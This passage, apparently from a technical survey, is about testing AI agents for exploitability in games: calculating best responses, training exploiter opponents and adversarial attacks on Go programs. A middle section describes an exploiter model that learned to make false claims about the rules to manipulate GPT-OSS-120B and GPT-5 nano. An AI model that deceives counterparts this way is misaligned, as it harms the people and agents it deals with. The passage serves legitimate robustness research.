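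The other common way to reduce the calculation is to summarise the history, for instance by showing the model only the previous round. If the tester also keeps track of the round number, ten rounds need just 37 decision points. For the three-strikes agent, this method gives a badly wrong answer. The agent never sees more than one defection in the summary, so it always cooperates, and the calculated best response is to defect in every round for a total of 50. In a real match, that strategy would earn 22, less than cooperating would. The true best response is to defect in any two earlier rounds and again in the last, which earns 36.

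Playing the calculated opponent against the real model, in full matches with fresh samples, remedies most of these errors. The opponent's average earnings in these matches are a lower bound on what the best response can earn, even if every approximation used to calculate it was poor. If the calculation predicted 50 and the opponent earned 22, the summary left out something important.

### Games with no last round

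When a match continues after each round with probability $\delta$, there is no last round to work back from. There is a substitute if the tested policy has a short memory. Zhu and Lin (2026), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, proved that if a policy looks back at most $K$ rounds, some deterministic strategy that also looks back $K$ rounds is a best response to it. (They discount later payoffs by a fixed factor per round, which gives the same sums as a continuation probability.)

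Against tit-for-tat, this leaves only three patterns to compare. The opponent can cooperate forever, defect forever, or alternate, defecting whenever tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and cooperating whenever it is about to defect. Their expected totals are

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}, \qquad 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \frac{5}{1-\delta^2}.$$

The last one follows because the alternating opponent earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Cooperation beats permanent defection when $\delta$ is at least 1/2, just as it does against the grim strategy. It also beats alternation only when $3(1+\delta) \geq 5$, which means $\delta \geq 2/3$, or an expected length of at least three rounds. Alternating is the best response when $\delta$ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and permanent defection is best below 1/4.

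A tester who tried only always-defect would miss part of this. At $\delta = 0.6$, cooperating with tit-for-tat earns 7.5 in expectation and always defecting earns 6.5, so the agent would appear safe, but the alternating opponent earns 7.8.

### Akin's conditions

Strategies that look back one round can be tested without a search, at least when only the long-run average payoff matters. Such a strategy consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. These probabilities are $p_{CC}$, $p_{CD}$, $p_{DC}$ and $p_{DD}$, with the agent's own move first, so $p_{CD}$ is the probability that the agent cooperates after it cooperated and its opponent defected.

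Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, considered strategies that always continue mutual cooperation, so $p_{CC} = 1$. He excluded the strategy that simply repeats its own last move. Let $T$, $R$, $P$ and $S$ be the payoffs for betraying a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and being betrayed. He proved that no opponent can average more than $R$ if and only if

$$\frac{T-R}{R-S}\,p_{DC} \leq 1 - p_{CD} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{T-R}{R-P}\,p_{DD} \leq 1 - p_{CD}.$$

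With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, these conditions become $\tfrac{2}{3}p_{DC} \leq 1 - p_{CD}$ and $p_{DD} \leq 1 - p_{CD}$. Both limit how often the agent may return to cooperation after defecting, and the limit is stricter the more often it keeps cooperating after the opponent defects.

The proof is short. Over a long match, the agent must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back. Since it never abandons mutual cooperation, it only switches to defection after a betrayal. If $f_{CD}$ is the fraction of rounds with outcome $CD$, and so on, then

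$$(1 - p_{CD})\,f_{CD} = p_{DC}\,f_{DC} + p_{DD}\,f_{DD}.$$

Compared with mutual cooperation, the opponent gains 2 in each $CD$ round, loses 3 in each $DC$ round and loses 2 in each $DD$ round. Its average therefore exceeds 3 by $2f_{CD} - 3f_{DC} - 2f_{DD}$. Using the first equation to replace $f_{CD}$, and multiplying through by $1 - p_{CD}$, gives

$$f_{DC}\,\big[2p_{DC} - 3(1-p_{CD})\big] + f_{DD}\,\big[2p_{DD} - 2(1-p_{CD})\big].$$

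Akin's conditions hold exactly when neither bracket is positive, and then no pattern of play can put the opponent ahead. This is true however much the opponent remembers and however it chooses its moves, because the argument uses only the frequencies of the four outcomes.

| Strategy | $p_{CC}, p_{CD}, p_{DC}, p_{DD}$ | $\tfrac{2}{3}p_{DC}$ | $p_{DD}$ | Limit, $1-p_{CD}$ | Can an opponent average more than 3? |
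|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | No |
| **Grim** | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No, but it can average exactly 3 by defecting |
| **Always-cooperate** | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after 0 or 1, is a borderline case with these payoffs. Against always-defect, it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector averages 3, the same as it would have earned by cooperating. The agent averages 0.5, half of its security value. Its deviation gain is zero even though it is badly exploited. Akin therefore calls a strategy "good" only if it satisfies both conditions with strict inequality. Against such a strategy, an opponent can earn the cooperative payoff only if the agent earns it too.

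Akin's proof also shows that if an agent continues mutual cooperation but fails the conditions, at least one of two simple opponents will average more than 3 against it. One opponent always defects, and the other defects after each round of mutual cooperation and cooperates after any other outcome. A tester who knows that an agent looks back only one round therefore needs only these two opponents.

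The conditions ignore early gains, as *What You Gotta Know to Play Good in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2015) points out, and they also ignore final rounds. Tit-for-tat easily satisfies them, yet an opponent can still gain two extra points against it in a ten-round match. The same paper extends the conditions to games in which the players have different payoffs. The inequalities then use the opponent's payoffs, so an agent has to estimate how much the opponent values each outcome before it can know how forgiving it can be.

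### Why a language model only approximates such a strategy

Even if a prompt describes tit-for-tat perfectly, a language model's answer can depend on the round number, the wording or something that happened six rounds earlier, because the model receives the entire transcript. The four probabilities are then averages over many situations, and an opponent may be able to steer the match towards those where the model is most likely to cooperate after a defection.

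Strategies that require random choices pose a further difficulty. *Failure to Mix* (2025) finds that language models struggle to answer according to the probabilities a prompt prescribes. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) distinguishes the ability to choose the right probabilities from the ability to follow them. It cites Silva, who found that models can state the equilibrium of matching pennies but fail to play it, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, who found that models settle into making the same choice almost every time. In matching pennies, a model that plays heads 90% of the time loses an average of 0.8 points a game to an opponent that exploits this.

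Tit-for-tat does not need chance moves, since all its probabilities are 0 or 1. But a model that follows it imperfectly may still deviate enough to be exploitable. Suppose it fails to punish 40% of betrayals, when the safe limit is a third. The first condition then fails because 0.67 is greater than 0.6, and an opponent that defects after each round of mutual cooperation averages 3.08. The opposite mistake, an occasional unprovoked defection, is less of a concern here. It makes $p_{CC}$ slightly less than 1, which lowers the opponent's average in the algebra above, so the ceiling of 3 still holds. However, copies of the agent no longer average 3 with each other.

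### Limits on what can be calculated

If the tested agent is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, a best response only has to specify a move for each state. This is why the calculation for tit-for-tat was so small. Itzhak Gilboa (1988) found that the work of computing a best-response automaton grows at a manageable rate with the size of the machines when the number of players is fixed, but becomes intractable as the number of players grows. Each added player multiplies the number of joint states, so ten machines with ten states each have ten billion.

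The best response is also harder to calculate when a player doesn't know which agent it has met. Zhu and Lin considered an opponent population in which each player picks one short-memory strategy before the match and keeps to it. They showed that finding the best response is as hard as a class of planning problems that may have no general algorithm. A finite match avoids that extreme, but the best response still becomes more complicated. Suppose half the agents in a market always cooperate and half play tit-for-tat, and a newcomer plays ten rounds with one of them. Always defecting earns an average of 32, as does cooperating until the last round. A newcomer that defects once, cooperates once and then adapts to what it has learned earns 39.5. An opponent would face this kind of problem with the eight training runs that Piche and colleagues averaged together, because some were greedy and some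 cooperative.

Some strategies have no computable best response. Vicki Knoblauch (1994) showed this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Nachbar and Zame (1996) showed it for a large class of games with discounting, in the theorem described in the background section. These results apply only to endless games and only to responses that are exactly optimal. With discounting, a program can get as close to optimal as the tester likes by working backwards from a round so distant that nothing after it matters much. At $\delta = 0.9$ in the prisoner's dilemma, everything after round 81 is worth less than 0.01 in total. A strategy can therefore prevent every program from getting close to optimal only if distant rounds count as much as early ones.

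In a finite test, the only obstacle is computing time, as the background section explained. Looking ahead 81 rounds would mean evaluating about $2 \times 10^{48}$ histories. Even in an endless game, a language model with a fixed context window and no other memory can use only a limited amount of text, so in principle it is a short-memory strategy of the kind that Zhu and Lin's theorem covers. The impossibility results do rule out a general procedure that takes any program and returns its perfect exploiter for open-ended play. A best response calculated for ten rounds has not been shown to be the best response in a longer game.

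### Exact results in card games

Hidden cards complicate backward induction because the opponent must make the same move in all histories that look the same to it, weighing them by how likely they are. A set of histories that a player cannot tell apart is called an *information state*.

Listing every complete plan quickly becomes impractical, because each additional two-way decision doubles the number of plans. *Game of Thought* (2026; unrelated to the similarly named paper by Kempinski and colleagues) describes the usual solution, the *sequence form*. It represents a strategy by the probabilities of a player's own sequences of moves, and its size grows only with the size of the game tree. With this representation, a best response is the solution to a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve exactly.

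Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used this method in three games. Three-card Kuhn poker has 12 information states, Leduc poker has 936, and a two-player version of Liar's Dice has 24,576. The policies they tested were search programs written by a language model, so the model itself never played. They ran the program 20 times at each information state and averaged its move probabilities.

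Polasa and colleagues tested language models in the same two poker games. Their exploitability figure for random play in Kuhn poker matches the one from Li and colleagues, which indicates that the two groups defined exploitability the same way. The table gives exploitability in Kuhn poker.

| Policy | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| **Gemma-3-1B** | 0.833 |
| **Qwen3-0.6B** | 0.750 |
| **Uniformly random play** | 0.458 |
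| **SmallThinker-4B** | 0.326 |
| **SmallThinker-4B policy after training by Polasa and colleagues** | 0.213 |
| **Search program discovered by Li and colleagues** | 0.124 |
| **Standard equilibrium-finding algorithm, 100 iterations** | 0.008 |

Two of the three untrained models were easier to exploit than a player who picks legal moves at random. A random player is hard to predict, but a best responder can exploit a model's strong preference for a bad move. These models are very small and Polasa and colleagues ran each one only once, so the figures are not evidence about leading systems. Training cut SmallThinker's exploitability in Leduc poker from 1.767 to 1.081, still far above the 0.096 that the equilibrium-finding algorithm reached in tests by Li and colleagues.

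Li and colleagues also found weak evidence that modelling the opponent can make a program more exploitable. Some of their programs used the opponent's past moves to guess which cards it held. Adding this feature to the best configuration for Leduc poker raised exploitability from 0.907 to 1.207. They attribute the increase to deception, since a worst-case opponent can choose its moves to mislead the program. The standard errors are 0.06 and 0.17, so the true increase may be smaller than the measured one.

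*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) tests stronger models in poker matches and measures their losses in big blinds (the larger of the compulsory bets) per hundred hands. The best model tested, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 16. GPT-4 lost 136, about twice as much as a player who folds every hand (65). These losses are lower bounds on exploitability, and they may be as loose as the bound for the Leduc agent in the background section.

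### Matrix games and markets

In a single-round zero-sum game, the best response is easy to calculate. The payoffs form a matrix, and the best response to a mixed strategy is whichever row or column has the highest average payoff against it. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used this calculation to test Qwen3.5-9B on randomly generated games that the model could not have seen before. Given a matrix, the model produced a mixed strategy for each player. An answer counted as a success if the players' average gain from switching to a best response was less than a tenth of the range of payoffs in the matrix. The researchers took the best of four answers for each game.

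The untrained model succeeded in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. The simple rule of picking the action with the best worst case succeeded in 72%, 74% and 28%. Showing the model three solved examples made it do worse. The model did perfectly on well-known textbook games, which supports Piche and colleagues' decision to leave out the name of the prisoner's dilemma.

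Nie and colleagues then trained the model on solved games with two and three actions. On games with five actions, success rose to 61%, or 33% if only the first answer counted. The lower figure is more relevant to an agent in use, because nobody will be there to pick its least exploitable answer. Both figures measure strategies the model wrote down, and a model that can state a mixed strategy may still fail to play it.

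Outside zero-sum games, researchers have mostly compared language models with an equilibrium they can derive on paper. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) placed models in a market where two firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on their combined output. One opponent, the "Nash agent", produced the equilibrium quantity in every period. In three runs per model, GPT-4 settled on the equilibrium more reliably and in fewer periods than GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. These models are several generations old. An opponent that never reacts also cannot take advantage of a model's mistakes, so this pairing tests whether the model can find a best response but not whether another firm could exploit it.

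*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 workshop paper, comes closer to that question. It covers auctions, markets and public goods games whose equilibria can be worked out analytically. It compares the models' results with the equilibrium and with their results against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much, gave way to pressure, and gave opening offers too much weight (anchoring). They often reached inefficient outcomes even in simple games.

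The harm from departing from equilibrium depends on the game. Suppose four players in a public goods game have ten coins each, and the organiser doubles whatever they put in a common pot and divides the total equally among them. A player gets back only half of each coin it contributes, so in equilibrium nobody contributes and everyone keeps ten. If four models contributed everything, they would be as far from equilibrium as possible, but each would end up with twenty. If only one contributed everything and the others kept their coins, it would end up with five. That model is equally far from equilibrium in both cases, so a tester also needs to know what it earned and whether it kept contributing after the others stopped.

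## Training an opponent to find weaknesses

When a game has too many histories to list, a tester can instead train an opponent by reinforcement learning. The opponent plays the tested agent repeatedly, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to higher payoffs more likely. This works even for a proprietary model that the tester can reach only through prompts, because the opponent needs just the model's answers.

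### Why the tested policy has to stay fixed

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the learner's environment follows the same rules throughout training. A partner who is also learning breaks that assumption, since a trick that works today may stop working after the partner's next update. Freezing the tested agent removes the problem. Suppose the match is in state $s$, the exploiter plays $b$, and the frozen agent plays $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. The exploiter then faces these chances of reaching the next state $s'$, and this expected payoff:

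$$P'(s' \mid s, b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a, b), \qquad r'(s, b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,r(s, a, b).$$

Since $\pi$ is fixed, $P'$ and $r'$ are fixed too. The frozen agent is part of the environment, like the dice in backgammon, and the best strategy in that environment is by definition a best response to the agent.

The agent's weights and settings are frozen, but it still reacts to what happens during a match. A frozen tit-for-tat player still retaliates, for example, so the exploiter has to learn how much a defection will reduce its later payoffs. The state $s$ therefore has to include the match so far. If players have private hands, the exploiter uses only what it has observed.

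Training an exploiter is a poor choice when an exact best response can be calculated. Timbers and colleagues needed 150 seconds to train an exploiter for a Leduc poker policy, while calculating an exact best response takes about 30 microseconds. Against the Leduc agent from the background section, their trained exploiters found 93% of the exact NashConv (4.46 of 4.78).

### The training loop

The procedure has four steps:

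1. Freeze the tested agent, including its prompt, its temperature and the amount of reasoning it does.
2. Let the exploiter play it in many matches, and update only the exploiter, using only the exploiter's own payoff.
3. Stop training, switch off any random exploration, and measure both sides' payoffs in fresh games.
4. Repeat with other random seeds and starting points, and report the exploiter that gained the most.

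In the second step, rewarding the exploiter for the tested agent's losses as well would make it spiteful instead of rational.

Piche and colleagues did this step with a method called GRPO, which compares matches that began in the same way. In Trust-and-Split, they ran groups of $K$ matches with the same sequence of random hands. If $G_t^{(k)}$ is the exploiter's payoff from round $t$ onwards in match $k$, with later rounds counting slightly less, its *advantage* in that round is

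$$A_t^{(k)} = G_t^{(k)} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m \neq k} G_t^{(m)}.$$

The update makes the exploiter's messages and demands in that round more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Comparing matches within a group removes much of the luck, because a player who holds the winning hand in seven rounds will earn a lot whatever it does, but so will the same player in the group's other matches.

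The fourth step can overstate how well the winning exploiter performs. If ten exploiters are equally good, the one with the best result will on average appear about 1.5 standard errors better than it is. A tester should therefore play a new set of games with the winner and report the result of those games.

The amount of training the exploiter needed is also worth recording. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess player that loses to one clever line of play with a player that always resigns. Both lose every game to a best response, so they have the same exploitability, but an exploiter would take far longer to learn to beat the first.

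### A small model against larger ones

Piche and colleagues ran this loop in Trust-and-Split with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as the exploiter, training only a small set of weights added to the model. The frozen targets were their own Advantage Alignment agents and two OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano, both run at low reasoning effort. GPT-OSS-120B is an open model about 17 times the exploiter's size, and GPT-5 nano is a small proprietary model.

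| Frozen target | Training runs | Outcome | Time on one H100 processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 3 | Exploitation from about step 50 | About 56 hours per run |
| **GPT-5 nano** | 1 | Exploitation from about step 150 | About 56 hours, plus about $300 in API fees |
| **Advantage Alignment agents** | 8 | The exploiter learned to cooperate | About 12 hours per run |

The exploiter did badly against GPT-OSS-120B at first. After roughly 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger model, and from then on its payoff rose while GPT-OSS-120B's fell. The same thing happened with GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps. That might mean GPT-5 nano is harder to exploit, but the team did only one run because of the cost and rate limits on querying the model.

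All twelve runs together took about 320 hours of processor time, which is within reach of a university group. (The difference between 56 and 12 hours doesn't mean that the exploiters of GPT-OSS-120B had more practice. A model with 120 billion parameters is slower to run.)

### False claims about the rules

Some of the exploiter's gains came from lying about the game. Suppose GPT-OSS-120B holds rock and the exploiter holds scissors. Rock wins, so the coins are worth 10 each to GPT-OSS-120B and 1 each to the exploiter. In matches like this, the exploiter sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B went along with it. The exploiter trained against GPT-5 nano learned to make the same kind of claim, and it also worked.

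If both sides demand all ten coins when the exploiter holds the losing hand, each gets five, worth 5 to the exploiter and 50 to the victim. If the victim instead believes the exploiter's lie and asks for nothing, the exploiter gets all ten coins, worth 10 to it, and the victim gets nothing. The lie therefore raises the exploiter's payoff by 5 and lowers the victim's by 50. An exploiter that also took every coin when it held the winning hand would average the maximum of 55 a round, and its victim would average zero.

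The greedy agents from the cross-play tournament had no reason to learn such lies in self-play, because a lie earns nothing against a partner who demands ten coins regardless of the messages it receives. Lying helps only against a partner who acts on messages, which is presumably why the exploiter learned to lie when it trained against GPT-OSS-120B.

The lie is also easy to check, since doing so requires only the rule that rock beats scissors and no information about the opponent's private hand. In an example that Piche and colleagues examined, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning was devoted to arithmetic and did not address whether its opponent might be deceiving it. The model might have detected the lie with more reasoning, but the experiments used only the low reasoning setting.

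### The Advantage Alignment agents as targets

The exploiters ended up cooperating with the Advantage Alignment agents and gained no edge over them, possibly because retaliation would lose them more than they gained by grabbing coins. An exploiter that grabs coins with a losing hand gets five, worth 5 in total. If its partner retaliates in the next round, the exploiter has an even chance of holding the winning hand, in which case it gets 50 instead of 100. The expected loss is 25, five times the gain, so an exploiter should learn fairly quickly not to grab coins with a losing hand.

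As in the prisoner's dilemma, an exploiter could still gain by acting greedily only in the last round. Against a perfectly reciprocal partner, that would raise its average from 50 to 50.25 a round. A gain that small would be very hard to see on a training curve when each cooperative round yields either 100 or nothing. Cooperation is therefore probably close to the best response to these agents, but it is unlikely to be exactly the best.

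Piche and colleagues averaged their curves over the eight runs, which makes the result harder to interpret. If the targets included the two Advantage Alignment agents that had turned out greedy, their exploiters had no cooperative partner. The average could also hide a single successful exploiter. The payoffs of the best exploiter against each target would be more informative.

The results show that a cheap exploiter can find a weakness in a larger model without being told about it. But GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano both date from 2025, and much stronger models have replaced them at the frontier, so a leading model of 2026 might fare differently against the same training.

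### A separate exploiter for each seat

In Trust-and-Split, the agents take turns sending the first message, so one exploiter can practise both roles. In many other games, the seats differ for the whole round. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) handled this in *Beyond Reasoning* by training a separate exploiter for each seat in Liar's Poker.

In the version they studied most closely, three players each hold three private digits between 1 and 3. A player might bid "four 2s", claiming that the three hands together contain at least four 2s. The next player either challenges or bids higher. If everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder may raise it once. When the bidding ends, the players count the digits, and the bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid was correct or pays each of them one unit if it was not.

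The tested agent, Solly, is a small neural network that learned by self-play, not a language model. For each of several saved versions of Solly, or *checkpoints*, Dewey and colleagues trained one exploiter per seat while frozen copies of Solly filled the other two seats. Each exploiter trained for a million steps. Every 5,000 steps, the researchers switched off the exploiter's random exploration and measured its winnings over 1,000 rounds. They reported the average of the last ten measurements.

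The exploiters won about 1.0 unit a round from a version of Solly that had trained for only 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 from the later versions. A player who won every round with a correct bid would score the maximum of 2. The three seats gave similar results. Because the game is zero-sum, three copies of Solly average zero across the seats, so the average exploiter score equals Solly's average deviation gain without subtracting a baseline. For a single seat, a tester would have to subtract what Solly scores there, since bidding first may help or hurt.

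If the score falls across checkpoints, further training may be making the agent harder to exploit, or the exploiters may be missing weaknesses that remain. To check whether their exploiter was too small, Dewey and colleagues trained one with layers four times as large. It did no better, but they still describe their figures as lower bounds.

In the two-player game, they could compare a trained exploiter with other opponents. The figures are units won from Solly per 100 hands.

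| Solly's opponent | Hands played | Opponent's winnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained exploiter** | 1,000 | 12 | 3 |
| **Elite human players** | 100 | 4 | 10 |
| **OpenAI o3** | 1,000 | −9 | 3 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 1,000 | −19 | 3 |

The human players included former Wall Street traders who had spent years playing for high stakes. They won less than the exploiter, though 100 hands are too few to be sure they were worse at beating Solly. The exploiter was a network with three layers of 64 units, which is tiny by current standards.

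The 2026 models in the study, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all lost to Solly when they played without help. Each model typically played 200 hands, which gives a standard error of about 7 units per 100 hands. These matches don't measure the models' exploitability, because Solly had not trained against them. Dewey and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and o3 hardly ever allowed for bluffing and that their bids revealed a lot about their hands. They suspect that people who adapt to their opponents would easily beat such models in games with several players. If so, a trained exploiter should be able to do the same.

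### Earlier exploiters in poker and Go

Researchers built automatic exploiters for game-playing programs well before applying them to language models. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced *local best response*, a method that requires no training. It needs the probability that the tested program would take each action with each possible hand. At the start of a deal, it assigns equal probability to each of the program's possible two-card hands. After each action by the program, it multiplies each hand's probability by the probability that the program would take that action with that hand, then rescales the results to sum to one.

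It then looks one move ahead. Suppose the pot holds $p$ chips, calling costs $c$, and the program would fold with probability $f$ after an extra bet of $x$. If $w$ is the chance of winning when it does not fold, the method values the bet at

$$f\,p + (1-f)\,\big[\,w\,(p + x) - (1-w)\,(c + x)\,\big].$$

Local best response assumes that nobody bets again. The assumption is crude, but the method follows the rules of poker, so its winnings are a lower bound on what a best response would win. It won more than three big blinds a hand from every competition program that Lisý and Bowling tested, while a player who folds every hand loses 0.75. The best programs in the 2016 competition had beaten each other by less than 0.024 big blinds a hand, so their match results did not show how exploitable they all were. Act1, the program that lost least to local best response, had lost to one of the others in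 the competition.

Timbers and colleagues made the method usable in other games by replacing the poker-specific formula with a neural network that learns to value positions while it trains against the target. In Go, their exploiter learned to beat a program they had trained in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system. It won by exploiting the way computer Go counts the score, steering the game to an ending that human players would have scored as a win for its opponent.

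In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Their first exploiter tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). Training the exploiter took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the exploiter lost all 1,000 test games.

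Another exploiter, trained against the patched program, learned to let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then capture the entire ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to play far better than any human. Training it took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet both exploiters lose to amateurs. An exploiter only needs to be good at beating its target, which is also why a 7-billion-parameter model could exploit GPT-OSS-120B.

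KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the ring attack to the program's training. The original attack soon stopped working, but with further training it won 47% of games again, using a slightly different version of the same idea. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed this up with tests of three defences:

- **Training on examples of the attack.** A new exploiter beat a later version of KataGo, which had more of this training, in 91% of games. It did so with an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. A ring attack also still worked.
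- **Alternating attack and defence.** The researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender reliably beat the earlier attackers, but a new exploiter won 81% of games against it with less than 5% of the defender's training compute.
- **Changing the type of neural network.** They trained a Go program with a different architecture, in case KataGo's was to blame. It lost 78% of games to a ring attack.

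The first two win rates were measured with the defending programs doing a moderate amount of search, and the new exploiters did worse when those programs searched more. Tseng and colleagues also found that it was easy to defend against any attack that stayed the same. Results from old exploiters are therefore poor evidence about a retrained agent, and the tester has to train new exploiters after each change.

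### How a weak exploiter hides a weakness

If an exploiter finds no weakness, the agent may be robust or the exploiter may be too weak. The simplest way to get a false pass is to stop training the exploiter too early. A tester who stopped after 100 steps with GPT-5 nano would have missed the exploit that appeared around step 150.

Training an exploiter until it stops improving can still miss serious weaknesses. The new exploiter that Tseng and colleagues trained against their nine-round defender levelled off at a 4% win rate when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. The last attacker from the nine rounds, which had more training and a different starting point, won 42% of games against the same defender even when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. If the researchers had trained only the new exploiter, the defender would have looked safe at high levels of search.

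Poor exploration is harder to detect. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess program and ran their exploiter against checkpoints of it. The exploiter beat the checkpoint from 50,000 training steps but failed against every one from 100,000 steps onwards. These later checkpoints were still beatable, since even with search the program could not beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess engine. Timbers and colleagues believe their exploiter never won a game by chance and so had no wins to learn from.

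Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with an early, weak version of KataGo and moving to a stronger one whenever the exploiter was winning often enough. The splitting games are easier to learn than chess or Go, but an exploiter can still get stuck on a mediocre strategy. In the experiment by Tseng and colleagues, three of the intermediate defenders seemed unusually robust because the attackers trained against them had got stuck, but the final attacker beat all three.

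Getting stuck is a particular concern with language models, because an exploiter usually starts as a chat model with cooperative habits. It could settle into cooperating with the tested agent without seriously trying anything else. Tseng and colleagues found the two-stone trick by starting from an early exploiter that had not yet learned the ring attack. Testers of language models could similarly start some exploiters from agents that are already greedy.

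The exploiter may also be unable to carry out the attack. Lisý and Bowling varied which bets local best response could make and in which betting rounds. In the restricted versions, it only checked or called during the first two of the four rounds. The table gives its winnings in big blinds per hand.

| Bets allowed | Rounds | Against Hyperborean 2013 | Against Act1 | Against "Full cards" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
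| **Pot-sized and all-in** | Last two | 4.0 | 2.6 | −0.5 |
| **56 sizes** | All four | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| **56 sizes** | Last two | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

"Full cards" is a program that keeps track of its exact cards but was designed around only pot-sized and all-in bets. When local best response could make only those bets, it lost half a big blind a hand, and the program looked very solid. With more bet sizes, local best response won 2.4 big blinds a hand. The first test missed the program's weakness because the exploiter couldn't make the bets that revealed it.

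However, more freedom does not always help. Local best response won eight times as much against Hyperborean 2013 when it had to wait until the last two rounds to bet. It looks only one move ahead, so when it could bet early, it did so before it had learned much about the other hand, whereas a better planner would have waited.

A language-model exploiter is similarly limited by what it can say and do. Split No-Comm has no messages, so no exploiter trained there could discover that GPT-OSS-120B accepts false claims about the rules. Piche and colleagues also gave their exploiter a small penalty for drifting from the original Qwen model. Such penalties help keep a model's text coherent, but they discourage strange strategies like those used in the Go attacks.

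Testers can check an exploiter by training it against an agent with a known weakness. Timbers and colleagues did this in simplified no-limit poker, using very bad players whose exploitability they could calculate. Their method achieved 99% of the possible gain against a player who acts at random, but only 69% against one who always calls. Local best response, another method, achieved 65% against the random player and 99% against the one who always calls, so each method missed about a third of the possible gain against a player that the other exploited almost fully.

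The GPT-OSS-120B experiment is a partial check of this kind for Piche and colleagues, since it shows that their training can find a large exploit in Trust-and-Split when one exists. A closer check would be to train the exploiter against the cooperators trained on summed rewards, which are built on the same 7-billion-parameter model as the Advantage Alignment agents and are known to lose to greedy opponents. If the exploiter failed to learn to exploit those cooperators, its failure against the Advantage Alignment agents would be very weak evidence that those agents resist exploitation.

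## Opponents that exploit an agent's willingness to adapt

The exploiters in the previous section practised against frozen agents. A deployed agent may keep adapting, either by reacting to what it sees during a match or because its developer keeps training it between matches. Adapting seems like a good defence against greedy opponents, because an agent that has worked out what its opponent does and plays the best response earns at least its security value, since playing safe is always an option. For example, against an opponent that always defects, the agent defects too, and both sides get 1 a round.

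An agent that adapts to its opponent can be exploited because the opponent chooses what the agent responds to. In a game of chicken, for example, two drivers might get 2 each if both swerve and −5 each if both keep going. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. When one driver has visibly committed to keep going, the other's best response is to swerve, so the committed driver gets 3 and the adaptable one gets 1.

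Always defecting works as a commitment in chicken, but in the prisoner's dilemma it only teaches the agent to defect too. To get more than 1 point per round in the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent has to make cooperating better for the agent than defecting, and it scores highest when the difference is small.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how to do this with a strategy that looks back only one round. The *extortion factor* sets how unequal the split will be. For a factor of 3 and the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one version of the strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

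| Previous round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 11/13 |
| **Extorter cooperated, opponent defected** | 1/2 |
| **Extorter defected, opponent cooperated** | 7/26 |
| **Both defected** | 0 |

Let $s_X$ be the extorter's average payoff over a long match and $s_Y$ its opponent's. Whatever the opponent does,

$$s_X - 1 = 3\,(s_Y - 1).$$

The rule behind Akin's conditions, that a player switches to defection as often as it switches back, proves this too. With the extorter's move written first, and both sides multiplied by 26, it gives

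$$4f_{CC} + 13f_{CD} = 7f_{DC}.$$

The quantity $(s_X - 1) - 3(s_Y - 1)$ is −4 in rounds when both cooperate, −13 when only the opponent defects, 7 when only the extorter defects and 0 when both defect. Its average is therefore $-4f_{CC} - 13f_{CD} + 7f_{DC}$, which is zero by the equation above. As in Akin's proof, this holds even if the opponent has a longer memory.

The extorter therefore takes three quarters of whatever the two players earn beyond mutual defection, and the opponent can raise its own payoff only by raising the total. That surplus is 4 in a round of mutual cooperation, 3 in a round with one defector and 0 when both defect. The equation also limits mutual cooperation to 7/11 of all rounds. The opponent reaches that limit, and avoids mutual defection entirely, by always cooperating. The extorter then defects in the other 4/11 of the rounds, and the payoffs are

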